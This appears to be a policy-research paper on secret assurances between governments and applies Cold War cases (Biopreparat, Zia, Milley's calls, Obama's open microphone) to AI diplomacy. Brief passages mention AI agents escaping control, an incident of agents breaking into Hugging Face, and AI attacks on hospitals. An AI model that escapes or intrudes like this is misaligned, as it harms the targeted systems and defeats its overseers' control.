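The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then built an enormous secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments suspected this for years. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts thought the anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory but could not prove it.

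Britain and the United States got much better evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network of laboratories and work on a strain of plague that antibiotics could not treat. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a confidential protest, and Soviet officials assured them that the country had no such programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev about the matter in a memorandum that the journalist David Hoffman later published. Historians still disagree about how much Gorbachev knew, but he must have known of the question after Zaikov's memorandum. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher each raised it with him in person that June.

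Officials in London and Washington who had read Pasechnik's account had little reason to believe the Soviet denials. Yet both governments kept the dispute private because they were negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and large cuts in conventional and nuclear forces. They feared that a public scandal would help his hardline opponents and the critics of arms control in the West. A Soviet official who expected this restraint would have felt little pressure to tell the truth.

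The Soviet side did agree to visits, and in January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw test chambers and other equipment that made little sense for civilian research. Their hosts described the work as defensive and restricted what the visitors could see. At a virus institute in Siberia, a staff member told a British inspector that the laboratory was working with smallpox, which it was not supposed to have, before senior colleagues cut the conversation short. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. Pasechnik had told Western intelligence which places to visit and what to look for, and without him the same tour might have left the visitors only vaguely suspicious.

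In December 1991, a Soviet team that included Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, paid a return visit to American sites. Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, had by his own account always assumed that the United States was lying about having ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, until the visit convinced him otherwise. American leaders had been giving an honest assurance for more than twenty years, and the people running the rival programme had not believed it. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave American intelligence a fuller account than Pasechnik's.

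In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted to Western leaders that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, and in April he banned it by decree. The West then had to judge a new assurance, that the work had stopped, which it also could not fully verify. Under a joint statement of September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's civilian sites, but the visits ended within a few years. Russia wanted access to Western drug companies, which had trade secrets to protect, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Both sides faced the trade-off between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

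The parallel with AI is fairly close. Biopreparat's fermenters and laboratories could have served civilian medicine, much as a data centre can serve a chatbot company. Outsiders learned what the buildings were for because two senior scientists told them. A government given an assurance about a rival's AI laboratories may similarly learn more from one well-placed engineer than from years of satellite photographs, but it cannot arrange for the engineer to defect in time.

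### Zia's assurances on uranium enrichment

General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, assured the United States throughout the 1980s that his country's nuclear programme was peaceful, despite evidence to the contrary. Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, in a plant that no foreign inspector could enter. In 1982 President Reagan twice sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with American intelligence on Pakistan's purchases abroad. Zia denied everything. Walters cabled Washington that Zia either did not know what was going on or was a superb liar.

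Zia visited the White House that December. Reagan wrote in his diary that Zia had given his word that Pakistan was not building a nuclear bomb, and added approvingly that Zia was dedicated to helping the Afghans against the Soviet Union. Soviet troops had occupied Afghanistan since 1979, and American weapons reached the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Congress had passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring nuclear weapons technology. If Reagan had openly called Zia a liar, he would have endangered the aid to Pakistan and the supply line to Afghanistan.

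In September 1984 Reagan tried to replace the general promise with a specific one that American intelligence could check. He wrote to Zia asking him not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, a level suitable for power-station fuel but far below the roughly 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer. Zia agreed. Within about two years American intelligence had concluded that Kahuta was exceeding the limit. In July 1987 American agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges.

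The specific promise made it easier to establish that Zia had broken his word, but it did not make Washington act on what it knew. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. This was a narrower question than whether Zia was telling the truth, because a country can produce the material for a bomb and leave the last parts unassembled. Reagan signed the certification again in December 1987. His successor, George H. W. Bush, refused in October 1990, about twenty months after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

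American officials could therefore accept Zia's word without believing it, because his assurance let them continue a policy they valued more. Similarly, a government that needs a rival's cooperation on trade or on a war elsewhere may accept an explanation of an AI incident that its own analysts reject, and the rival may then wrongly conclude that its lie was believed.

In a 2015 conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann treats promises like Zia's as cheap talk, since governments make them whether they want bombs or electricity. He expected observers to rely more on costly signals, such as joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or investing heavily in nuclear power. He tested this by looking at which states became targets of military disputes once they could make bomb material. The costly signals made no detectable difference. States whose leaders had once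 been rebels were significantly more likely to become targets, which suggests that foreign governments judged the leader's past more than the country's commitments.

However, military disputes are a rough measure of what governments believe. American officials strongly suspected Pakistan of seeking a bomb but responded by sending it weapons and money, so a count of disputes would not reflect their distrust.

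Intelligence can also mislead the recipient. Fuhrmann cites a secret State Department telegram from July 1972 reporting that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons and that there was no evidence it had decided to stage a "peaceful" nuclear test. Preparations were already under way, and India carried out a nuclear explosion in 1974. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had continued its banned weapons programmes. Outsiders exposed the Soviet and Pakistani lies by tracing people and purchases. A programme that needed fewer of both might have stayed hidden, and a recipient with no evidence of cheating cannot tell whether the promise is honest or such a programme exists.

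### Which promises leave a record

These cases cannot show how often private assurances succeed, because scholars study the ones that had important consequences and left records. If a leader made a secret offer that his rival ignored, and neither side took notes, nobody can study it. Robert Kennedy nearly left such a gap in the record when he handed back Khrushchev's letter, and historians know why he did it largely because Dobrynin reported to Moscow. Lies by governments that never suffered a defection or opened their archives are probably missing too.

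The records also show what people said better than why they believed each other. For motives, researchers often have to rely on memoirs, whose writers have reputations to protect. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he and Zhou discussed Taiwan only briefly at their first meeting in July 1971, but the declassified transcript shows a long discussion. For this reason, Framel made little use of the memoirs of Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy and preferred the White House recordings, since almost nobody in the room knew about the microphones. No comparable recordings exist for the Kremlin in 1962, so there is weaker evidence of what Khrushchev thought of the promise than of what Kennedy thought of Khrushchev.

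Researchers can reduce the problem of selection by reading everything that survives from a single confrontation. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, did this for the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when Khrushchev repeatedly threatened to end Western access to West Berlin. They asked which Soviet signals changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve, meaning Moscow's willingness to use force over the city.

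The study used more than 18,000 documents. Of these, 3,977 were State Department telegrams recording what Soviet officials said in private, 10,715 were translations of broadcasts and press releases covering public statements, and 3,726 were internal White House papers showing how American leaders judged the threat. A search of the *New York Times* also found 91 hostile acts. In 81 of them, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military transports, and another was the construction of the Berlin Wall.

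The researchers cut the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified some 1,900 of them by hand, by whether each expressed Soviet resolve or a perception of it. They then trained a statistical model on these to classify the other 35,000 or so. This let them count, week by week, how many threats Soviet officials made in each channel and how many White House papers expressed concern.

Katagiri and Min found that actions influenced the White House most, private statements less, and public statements least. They also found that the content of public statements varied more from one to the next, which they attribute to mixed audiences. A Soviet broadcast might be aimed at East Germans, Soviet citizens and American officials at once. Kennedy valued the private channel for the same reason. In October 1961 he wrote to Khrushchev that their letters must stay "wholly private" to keep them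 free of Cold War polemics.

The ranking contradicts the usual theory of audience costs, which implies that public threats should be the most believable because a leader suffers politically for backing down. But the researchers inferred the ranking from timing. If Soviet private threats and White House concern rose in the same week, they generally treated the threats as a cause of the concern, although some other event could have caused both. They also could not test the ranking separately for the most dangerous months, June to November 1961, because that period had too few weeks for a useful statistical analysis.

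A larger difficulty for private AI assurances is that the study measures how well private messages convey resolve, not how well they reassure. A White House official who doubts a private threat can still prepare for it as a precaution, but if he doubts a private promise, the cautious response is to ignore it. Private messages could therefore be quite effective at frightening a rival but much less effective at calming one. The finding about noise probably transfers better, because a message written for one reader should be easier to interpret whether it contains a threat or a promise.

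One document in Katagiri and Min's collection contains both a warning and an offer of secrecy. In December 1963 Dobrynin told Thompson, in confidence, that American soldiers at a Berlin checkpoint had thrown stones and bottles at East German border guards and aimed rifles at them. He warned that such acts could have serious consequences, and said that Moscow did not intend to publish the complaint. Katagiri and Min's model gave the passage an 89 per cent probability of expressing resolve, but it had no category for Moscow's offer to keep a dangerous incident quiet.

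## What happened when private assurances became public

Historians learned of many private Cold War messages only after the people who sent them had left office. When a private message comes out while its sender is still in office, observers can see what penalty the sender faces. The public may punish a leader for what she promised, for hiding the promise, or for lacking the authority to make it. The usual penalty is probably smaller than famous cases suggest, because people tend to forget exposures that caused no scandal.

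### General Milley's calls to Beijing

In the autumn of 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Milley summed up his message as "We are not going to attack you" in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021).

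The public learned of the calls in September 2021, eight months after the second one, from press reports about *Peril*, a book by journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. According to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021), the book described the calls as secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China first if he were ordered to attack. KTVZ reported that Trump and his allies called for Milley to resign and be tried for treason. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) wrote to the defense secretary, demanding the transcripts and questioning Milley's respect for the chain of command.

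Milley defended himself largely by saying he had been authorised to speak. He testified that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed the first call and that eight people sat in on it. The Chinese asked for the second call, which eleven people attended. Soon afterwards, Milley told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about it. He also gave the Senate committee a timeline showing that he had spoken to Li in December 2019 and April 2020. Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary in January 2021, said he had not authorised the second call. Milley said he had coordinated it with Miller's staff and briefed Miller later that day.

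Critics objected less to the basic message, which Milley said was also the president's intention. The alleged promise of a warning was far more damaging. Milley denied it before a House committee the next day, saying, "I'm not going to tip off any enemy" (Task & Purpose, 2021). He did recall telling Li that tension would build before any war and that he would call. Li could have taken this as a courtesy or as a pledge.

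A real pledge to warn would have been worth more to Li than the denial. The chairman is by law outside the chain of command, so Milley could report what he believed the president intended but could not stop an attack. A promise to betray an attack plan could also have ruined him if it came out, because an officer could hardly defend it, no matter who had approved the call. In Yarhi-Milo's theory, that kind of risk makes a secret promise believable.

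Milley kept his job under President Joe Biden and retired in September 2023. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and within days his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, revoked Milley's security detail and suspended his security clearance. CBS News reports that Hegseth also ordered an inquiry into whether to reconsider Milley's rank. On his last day in office, Biden had given Milley a pardon, which protected him from prosecution but did not preserve his clearance.

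Axios' *Gen. Milley to lose security detail, clearance and face probe, Pentagon says* (2025) quotes a Pentagon official's explanation that "undermining the chain of command is corrosive to our national security". The Pentagon did not specify what conduct it meant, according to Liebermann's *Defense secretary revokes security detail and clearance for Trump critic*. The Washington Times (2025) connected the penalties to the China calls, which Trump officials said had exceeded Milley's authority. But Milley had also become a prominent critic of Trump, so it is hard to say how much of the punishment was for the calls. In May 2025, Shane's *Senators demand new investigation into former Gen. Milley’s conduct* reported that Republican senators had requested a new investigation over what they saw as attempts to undermine civilian control of the military.

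Exposure could not affect the promise, because Trump had already left office without attacking China. But it may have affected later promises, because an officer who has to make a similar call now knows that a future administration may punish him for it, even if the current one has approved it.

### Obama's open microphone

Barack Obama's remark to Dmitry Medvedev became public almost immediately because journalists' microphones picked it up without either man realising. On 26 March 2012, at a nuclear security summit in Seoul, Obama told the outgoing Russian president that the two countries could resolve their dispute over missile defence, but that the incoming president, Vladimir Putin, should give him "space". Obama said that this was his last election and that he would have "more flexibility" afterwards. Medvedev said he would pass this on.

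Obama's remark was vague even for a private assurance. Russia said that American missile defences in Europe threatened its nuclear deterrent, and Obama hinted that he might be easier to deal with on this after the November election, without saying what he would give up.

Mitt Romney, who became the Republican candidate for president that year, called the remark alarming and used it against Obama again in a televised debate in October. Obama clearly had the authority to discuss missile defence, but Republicans objected to possible concessions to Russia and to the timing, since he seemed to be postponing an unpopular policy until voters could no longer punish him for it. The day after the remark, Obama said that arms control required long consultations with the Pentagon and Congress, which were difficult in an election year. He won the election, though the remark may have lost him some votes.

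In March 2013 the Obama administration cancelled the last phase of its missile defence plan for Europe, the part that worried Moscow most, and announced more interceptors in Alaska to counter North Korea. Officials cited technical and budget problems with the European interceptors. Some Republicans suspected Obama was delivering what he had promised Medvedev, while Russian officials said the change did not meet their concerns. Once a private assurance is public, opponents can present any later decision that helps the rival as part of a secret deal, even if the government made it for other reasons.

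### The Hoare-Laval plan

The most severe penalty followed a secret bargain, not an assurance. Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. The British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, met in Paris that December and agreed on a plan to end the war by giving Italy a large part of the country and economic control over much of the rest. French newspapers published the outline within days.

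The British government had won an election a month earlier on a promise to support the League of Nations, which had condemned Italy's aggression. Newspapers, voters and many of the government's own members of parliament attacked the plan. The cabinet, which had approved the plan, abandoned it, and Hoare resigned on 18 December, ten days after he and Laval had agreed on it. Laval's government fell in January. Italy, which had not formally accepted the plan before it collapsed, captured the Abyssinian capital in May 1936.

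The public would probably have rejected the plan even if the two governments had announced it themselves, because it rewarded an aggressor at its victim's expense and broke an election promise. The leak mainly deprived ministers of time to prepare the public and Parliament. In Britain, Hoare's colleagues let him take most of the blame for a plan they had endorsed, but six months later he was back in the cabinet as head of the navy.

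Promises about AI could cause the same anger if they affected a third country. If Washington privately promised Beijing to withhold AI-based defences from Taiwan, for example, critics would probably attack the promise itself, and showing that he had followed the proper procedure would hardly help the president.

### Separating the penalties

Accusations of acting without authority are the easiest to prepare for. Milley could name the official who directed his first call, the people who listened and those he told afterwards. A minister who gives an AI assurance could also protect herself by getting written approval first. But every witness and document makes exposure more likely. Robert Kennedy avoided a written record of his promise about the missiles in Turkey, so if it had come out, he would have had little proof of what he had and had not agreed to.

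The penalty for secrecy is harder to measure because in each of these cases the public learned of the message and its concealment together, so critics could attack both. Milley's case suggests that whether a message counts as secret also depends on whose knowledge is considered. *Peril* could describe his calls as secret because most of the public did not know about them, although officials in several departments did.

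The size of a penalty can also depend on who holds power. Milley's opponents could do little to him in 2021, but three years later they controlled the Pentagon. A leader who gives an assurance about a ten-year AI project would have to consider how governments she cannot foresee will treat her and her officials.

### How secrets get out

Leaks can happen within hours, and the leaker often wants to stop the policy. Memoirs usually come later, when their authors want credit and have less to lose. Robert Kennedy's account of the missile crisis, published after his death, gave an early public hint of the promise about Turkey. *Peril* falls between the two, since it drew on interviews with officials while memories were fresh and the political fight was still going on.

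The recipient may also publish what it heard, especially after a change of government. In November 1917, after seizing power in Russia, the Bolsheviks published secret treaties between Russia and its allies, including plans to divide up the Ottoman Empire. A leader who confides in a rival therefore also depends on the discretion of that rival's successors.

Hackers and foreign intelligence services can expose a conversation without help from anyone in it. In March 2024, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT released a recording of German air force officers discussing Taurus cruise missiles on an online call. One officer had joined from a hotel in Singapore on an insecure connection. The recording embarrassed the German government, which was publicly refusing to send the missiles to Ukraine. It also revealed military details, including how Ukraine might use the missiles against a bridge to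 Crimea.

Legislators can find undisclosed commitments by questioning officials and demanding records. A congressional subcommittee set up in 1969 discovered American agreements on military aid and bases that Congress had not known about, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO. In Milley's case, legislators demanded records after the press reports, and his answers gave the public a much fuller account than it would otherwise have had.

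### Whether technology makes discovery more likely

*Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure* (2017) argues that covert operations are more likely to be exposed in places with dense communication networks, and that leaders who expect this will choose covert action less often. The paper tests this idea on declassified American military and electoral interventions against foreign governments during the Cold War, using five measures of how developed the target country's communications were. On all five, leaders were less likely to choose covert action over other options where exposure was more likely. The result also held up under different statistical models and placebo tests.

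The study is therefore good evidence that the danger of discovery affects what leaders choose, but weaker evidence about how often private assurances leak. A covert operation needs weapons, money and people in another country, which local witnesses might notice and report, while an assurance may need only a telephone call. For example, more phones in Beijing would not have made it much easier for outsiders to discover what Milley told Li.

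But travel has become harder to hide. In July 1971 Kissinger pretended to be ill in Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing. An envoy making a similar trip today might have to avoid hobbyists who track aircraft and anyone with a phone at the airport. Winter-Levy also mentions commercial satellite images, electronic whistleblowing and Bellingcat, the research group that apparently identified the Russian agents sent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal. British officials reportedly learned of several of its findings not long before the public did.

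Winter-Levy adds that knowing something is different from officially acknowledging it. Governments sometimes refuse to confirm a covert intervention that everyone knows about, which lets a rival avoid responding. A leaked AI assurance might survive in the same way if both governments declined to comment. Declining to comment would have been hard for Obama, because his own voice was on the recording.

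### When American law requires disclosure

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 so that presidents could not keep international agreements from it, but the original law covered only legally binding ones. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, writes that the executive branch increasingly got around the law by making non-binding agreements, probably the best known being the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 extended the law to "qualifying non-binding instruments", those that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy.

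The State Department must now send Congress the texts of new agreements and qualifying instruments every month, and normally publish them within 120 days after they take effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Whether officials would have to report a private oral promise about AI depends on its form.

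A binding agreement needs at least two parties that intend to accept legal obligations. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023) gives the example of a president promising money to another country after an earthquake. The promise might be an important commitment, but it would not be an international agreement, because only one side has undertaken anything. Much the same would be true if an American president promised China never to use AI against its nuclear forces. If China made a matching promise and both sides meant to be legally bound, they would have an agreement even if nobody had signed anything, and American officials would have to write it down and report it.

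It is less clear whether officials must put an oral promise in writing if it has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service points out that the law expressly requires this for oral agreements but not for oral non-binding instruments. A court could decide that Congress left them out on purpose. The State Department's regulations do not settle the question either. Their list of possible binding agreements includes an "oral agreement", while the list for non-binding instruments omits that term but includes "any undertaking".

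The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* also exempts from the requirement non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This exception covers many of the officials most likely to give private assurances. Milley's assurance would therefore almost certainly have been exempt even if someone had written it down. A cyber commander's promise to a foreign counterpart after an AI incident would probably be exempt too.

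The table applies these rules to some possible AI assurances. The answers are inferences from the law and regulations, since no court has ruled on such a case.

| What American officials do | Would they have to report it to Congress? |
|---|---|
| Explain by telephone that an AI agent escaped and nobody in government ordered the intrusion | Probably not, because this describes a past event and promises nothing |
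| Make a one-sided oral promise not to use AI against a rival's nuclear forces | Probably not, although the law on oral non-binding commitments is unclear |
| Exchange oral promises that both sides intend to be legally binding | Yes, and they would have to put the promises in writing |
| Agree on a secret, non-binding text through the State Department | Yes, if it could significantly affect foreign policy |
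| Agree on a similar text under the Defense Department's own authority | No |

Officials must report side letters agreed at the same time as a deal and in connection with it, so they cannot avoid the law by putting the sensitive part in a separate letter. They may put secret material in a classified annex, and they do not have to publish classified texts. The report still goes to the leaders of both parties in Congress and to the two foreign affairs committees, so a president would have to disclose the promise to some of the opposition's most senior members.

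A senior member of either committee can also demand a non-binding text that the State Department has not classed as significant. In April 2025 the most senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included them in its report the next month. But the secretary of state had already announced those arrangements, and members would find it much harder to request a promise they had never heard of.

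Enforcement of the reporting requirement is weak. GAO found that the State Department reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. The department asks other agencies each month for anything they should report, but the agency that made a non-binding commitment first decides whether it is significant enough to report. If only the president and one envoy knew about a promise, nobody else could notice that it hadn't been reported.

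In August 2026 a federal judge allowed the publisher of Lawfare, a legal affairs website, to continue a lawsuit over agreements that the State Department had published late or not at all. The lawsuit could make publication more reliable, but only for texts that the law requires the department to publish, and secret texts are exempt. Under the regulations, failing to follow them does not affect a non-binding instrument's status, so a foreign government could still cite a promise that Washington should have reported but did not.

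### A comparison with Britain

British law covers even fewer private assurances. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 generally requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The Act defines a treaty as a written agreement that is binding under international law, which excludes oral promises and non-binding texts.

The government's agreement with Rwanda on receiving asylum seekers shows how much this definition matters. In 2022 ministers avoided the treaty procedure by recording it in a non-binding memorandum, although they published the text. A committee of the House of Lords objected that such an important arrangement should have received proper scrutiny. After the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful, the government signed a treaty in December 2023.

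In 1924 Arthur Ponsonby, a junior British foreign minister, told Parliament that it should supervise serious commitments to other countries even when no signed document existed. But the 2010 Act put only the rule on treaties into law. A British prime minister could therefore give a rival an oral assurance about AI, and the Act would not require them to tell Parliament. An American president would at least have to ask lawyers whether the newer rules applied.

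### What exposure would add for AI

A leaked AI assurance could reveal technical secrets as well as the promise itself. If a government privately pledges not to use a new system against a rival's submarines, the rival already has reason to suspect that the system exists, and publication would give every other country with submarines the same reason. A leaked explanation of an accident could reveal a weakness in the system.

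The government might then have to reveal more to defend itself. Milley offered senators his emails, phone logs and witnesses, and said he would discuss the intelligence behind his calls in a closed session. A minister accused of covering up an AI attack would need comparable evidence to show that the incident was an accident. If the most convincing evidence was the agent's logs, releasing them might protect her reputation but expose the hospitals to copycat attacks.

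Involving AI companies would also increase the number of people who know about a promise. Patell and Guest note that the US military has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million. If a government promised to remove a dangerous ability from a military model, company engineers might have to do the work. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a promise has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With eleven people, the number on Milley's second call, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 10 per cent. If 50 engineers also know, the chance rises to 46 per cent.

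Managers could reduce this risk by giving the engineers instructions without telling them why. But an engineer who didn't know the reason might leak a misleading account. If she were told to make a model worse at finding submarines, she might tell a reporter that the government was sabotaging its own navy. To explain the change, ministers would then have to confirm the promise they had been trying to hide.

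A company might also expose the assurance unintentionally. If it published an incident report, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the report might contradict what a minister had privately told the other government. Even if she had spoken in good faith, the other government would have a public document showing she was wrong, and the opposition at home would want to know why she had given the assurance.

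## Experiments and surveys on how publics judge secret assurances

Voters usually learn of a secret assurance and its concealment at the same time, but researchers can use survey experiments to measure how much voters penalize each one separately. They write versions of a short story about a foreign policy decision that differ in one detail, randomly assign people to read one version, and compare their answers. The most relevant experiments are about covert wars, military build-ups and peace gestures, so applying their findings to AI takes some inference.

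### Secrecy and success

In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick measured how much Americans mind secrecy in itself. In November 2018 she ran three online experiments, each with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Every participant read two stories about American intervention abroad, for example to help rebels against a dictator who tortured his people. In one, the government informed the public, and in the other it kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had worked after a year and rated their approval again.

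Before participants knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by 0.60 points in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. Once they knew it, the penalty shrank to 0.16 and 0.29. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points. The averages below are derived from Myrick's regression results.

| Experiment | Open, failed | Secret, failed | Open, succeeded | Secret, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Troops, or money and weapons | 3.18 | 2.99 | 4.38 | 4.18 |
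| 2. Troops, sometimes against strong public opposition | 3.25 | 3.03 | 4.51 | 4.20 |
| 3. Secrecy that gave no military advantage | 3.29 | 2.92 | 4.62 | 3.98 |

In all three experiments, participants preferred a secret success to an open failure. They might have given the outcome too much weight because they read it last, so Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, who read everything before giving a single rating. Success still mattered at least four times as much as secrecy.

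The third experiment is the most worrying for a leader who hides an assurance from her opponents. In its secret version, the government kept the operation secret even though military experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. This lowered approval by 0.89 points before participants knew the result and by 0.55 points afterwards. A minister who kept a call private only to avoid a fight in parliament could therefore expect a larger penalty than one who could give voters a practical reason, such as that the call described a security flaw.

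In the second experiment, some participants read that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed the intervention, which lowered their approval. But Myrick found no evidence that participants minded secrecy more when the government was also defying public opinion. This result is more encouraging than the first for a leader who reassures a rival secretly because voters would object, since her position is similar.

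Myrick chose covert action partly because she expected people to mind secrecy more there than in routine foreign policy. A confidential telephone call might bother them less. However, participants could see what the secret operations had achieved, since the dictator either fell or stayed in power. An assurance that works prevents a war that voters may never believe was likely. The leader would then get little of the credit that made up for secrecy in the experiments.

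This also makes exposure a weaker deterrent to betrayal. Myrick's results suggest that voters might forgive a leader for breaking a secret promise if doing so clearly benefited the country, while a leader who kept such a promise would have no gain to show them.

### Who punishes a broken promise of peace

In a footnote, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. Takei (2025) reports the experiment in full in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*. It found a penalty for breaking a promise, but the penalty came from foreign onlookers, and the promise was a general one made in public.

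Takei surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024. They read about tension between China and Japan over Taiwan and a group of disputed islands, then about a massive military build-up that one of the two countries announces in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment (to a peaceful rise for China, or to military restraint for Japan). All of them then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments. Because both halves read about the same build-up, Takei could separate distrust of a country that broke its promise from dislike of the build-up itself.

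Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of participants who thought they would probably believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's average rating fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share who thought they would probably believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The penalty was also fairly narrow. Takei asked about support for the country's change of policy, willingness to work with its government, trust in its government, and trust in its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons across the two countries showed a significant loss, and participants were not significantly less willing to work with either government. Someone who had stopped believing China's promises might still want to cooperate with it on shared problems, which could well include AI accidents.

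Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and Takei's experiment cannot settle whether they would. Other evidence is mixed. As Takei recounts, Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Quek found a similar penalty in 2017 for breaking a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Phil Paolino repeated Levy's experiment in 2023, they did not find the penalty.

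Takei expected Americans to judge Japan more gently than China because people tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and a friend's on its circumstances. If Americans make allowances for an ally, they may make even more for their own government. Allies might also make allowances for Washington, so if Beijing revealed that the United States had broken a secret promise about AI, the governments whose trust Washington most needed might be among the most forgiving. Those governments would also have to decide whether to believe that the promise had ever existed, whereas Takei told participants about the earlier commitment.

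Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro studied an assurance aimed at the participants' own country. In their 2021 experiment, which Takei describes, China makes a threat in a dispute over the same islands (the Senkaku or Diaoyu) and promises peace if the United States gives way. American participants who read that China had broken commitments in another dispute found its assurance about 0.30 points less credible on a five-point scale. Takei points out that the version with the broken commitments also described more aggressive past behaviour by China, so participants may have been reacting to that.

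The experiment produced no significant evidence that a country's power changed the effect of its reputation. That is mildly reassuring about the power-shift problem, although a dispute over islands is very different from a decisive strategic advantage. Other survey experiments varied the size of a coming shift in power in a conflict involving the United States. When the shift was larger and more noticeable, participants worried more about whether commitments would hold and were more willing to use force. A government that expects a rival's AI to overtake its own could face the same pressure from its public, even after receiving a sincere assurance.

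In all these experiments, participants learned of the promise from the story, and none compared a public assurance with a private one. Takei notes that earlier research suggests public threats are more believable than private ones, and leaves it to future studies to test whether the same is true of assurances. Katagiri and Min's documents from the Berlin crisis suggest the opposite about threats, since private statements affected the White House more than public ones. Neither result necessarily applies to promises of restraint.

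### When the recipient's public needs to hear it

The recipient's leader also answers to voters. If he has publicly threatened to retaliate for an AI attack on his country's hospitals, he may lose support by backing down, even if he now thinks the attack was an accident.

In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) identified three ways one side in a dispute can make it easier for the other to retreat: a counterthreat, a reassurance, and an appeal to norms of proper conduct. His experiments showed that these strategies can reduce both the audience cost of backing down and the damage that people expect a retreat to do to their country's reputation. An opponent's later statements can therefore shrink an audience cost that looked fixed when a leader made his threat.

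But the public can respond only to a reassurance it hears. If nobody outside B's government suspects A, a private call lets B's leader wait without explaining himself, as Kurizaki's argument about private threats suggests. If he has already promised retaliation on television, a private call leaves him to justify backing down without A's public support. A would then help him more by saying publicly that the intrusion was an accident. The two governments could still keep the technical details secret and use a private call to agree on what each would tell the public.

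### Hawks, doves and who can afford a private assurance

According to an old saying in American politics, only Nixon could go to China, because his long anti-communist record protected him from the charge of weakness. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested this idea in a series of survey experiments and found that leaders known for favouring force (hawks) are in a better position at home to start a reconciliation than leaders known for favouring diplomacy (doves).

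The two researchers described their first experiment on the website Good Authority. Participants read about a fictional President Richards, who either made a peaceful gesture towards China or kept to the existing policy, and said whether they approved of how he was doing his job. They then learned whether China had responded with friendship or taken advantage of the United States, and answered again. Peaceful gestures made both hawkish and dovish presidents less popular, but the drop was smaller for hawks.

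The Senate's treatment of arms control treaties is roughly consistent with this. Of the major arms control agreements with Moscow since 1945, senators approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few agreements, that difference could be due to chance, but Republican presidents also generally won larger majorities. In 1972 senators approved Richard Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear forces in 1979 but withdrew it before a vote. In 2010 Barack Obama won approval for New START by 71 votes to 26, though most Republicans who voted opposed it.

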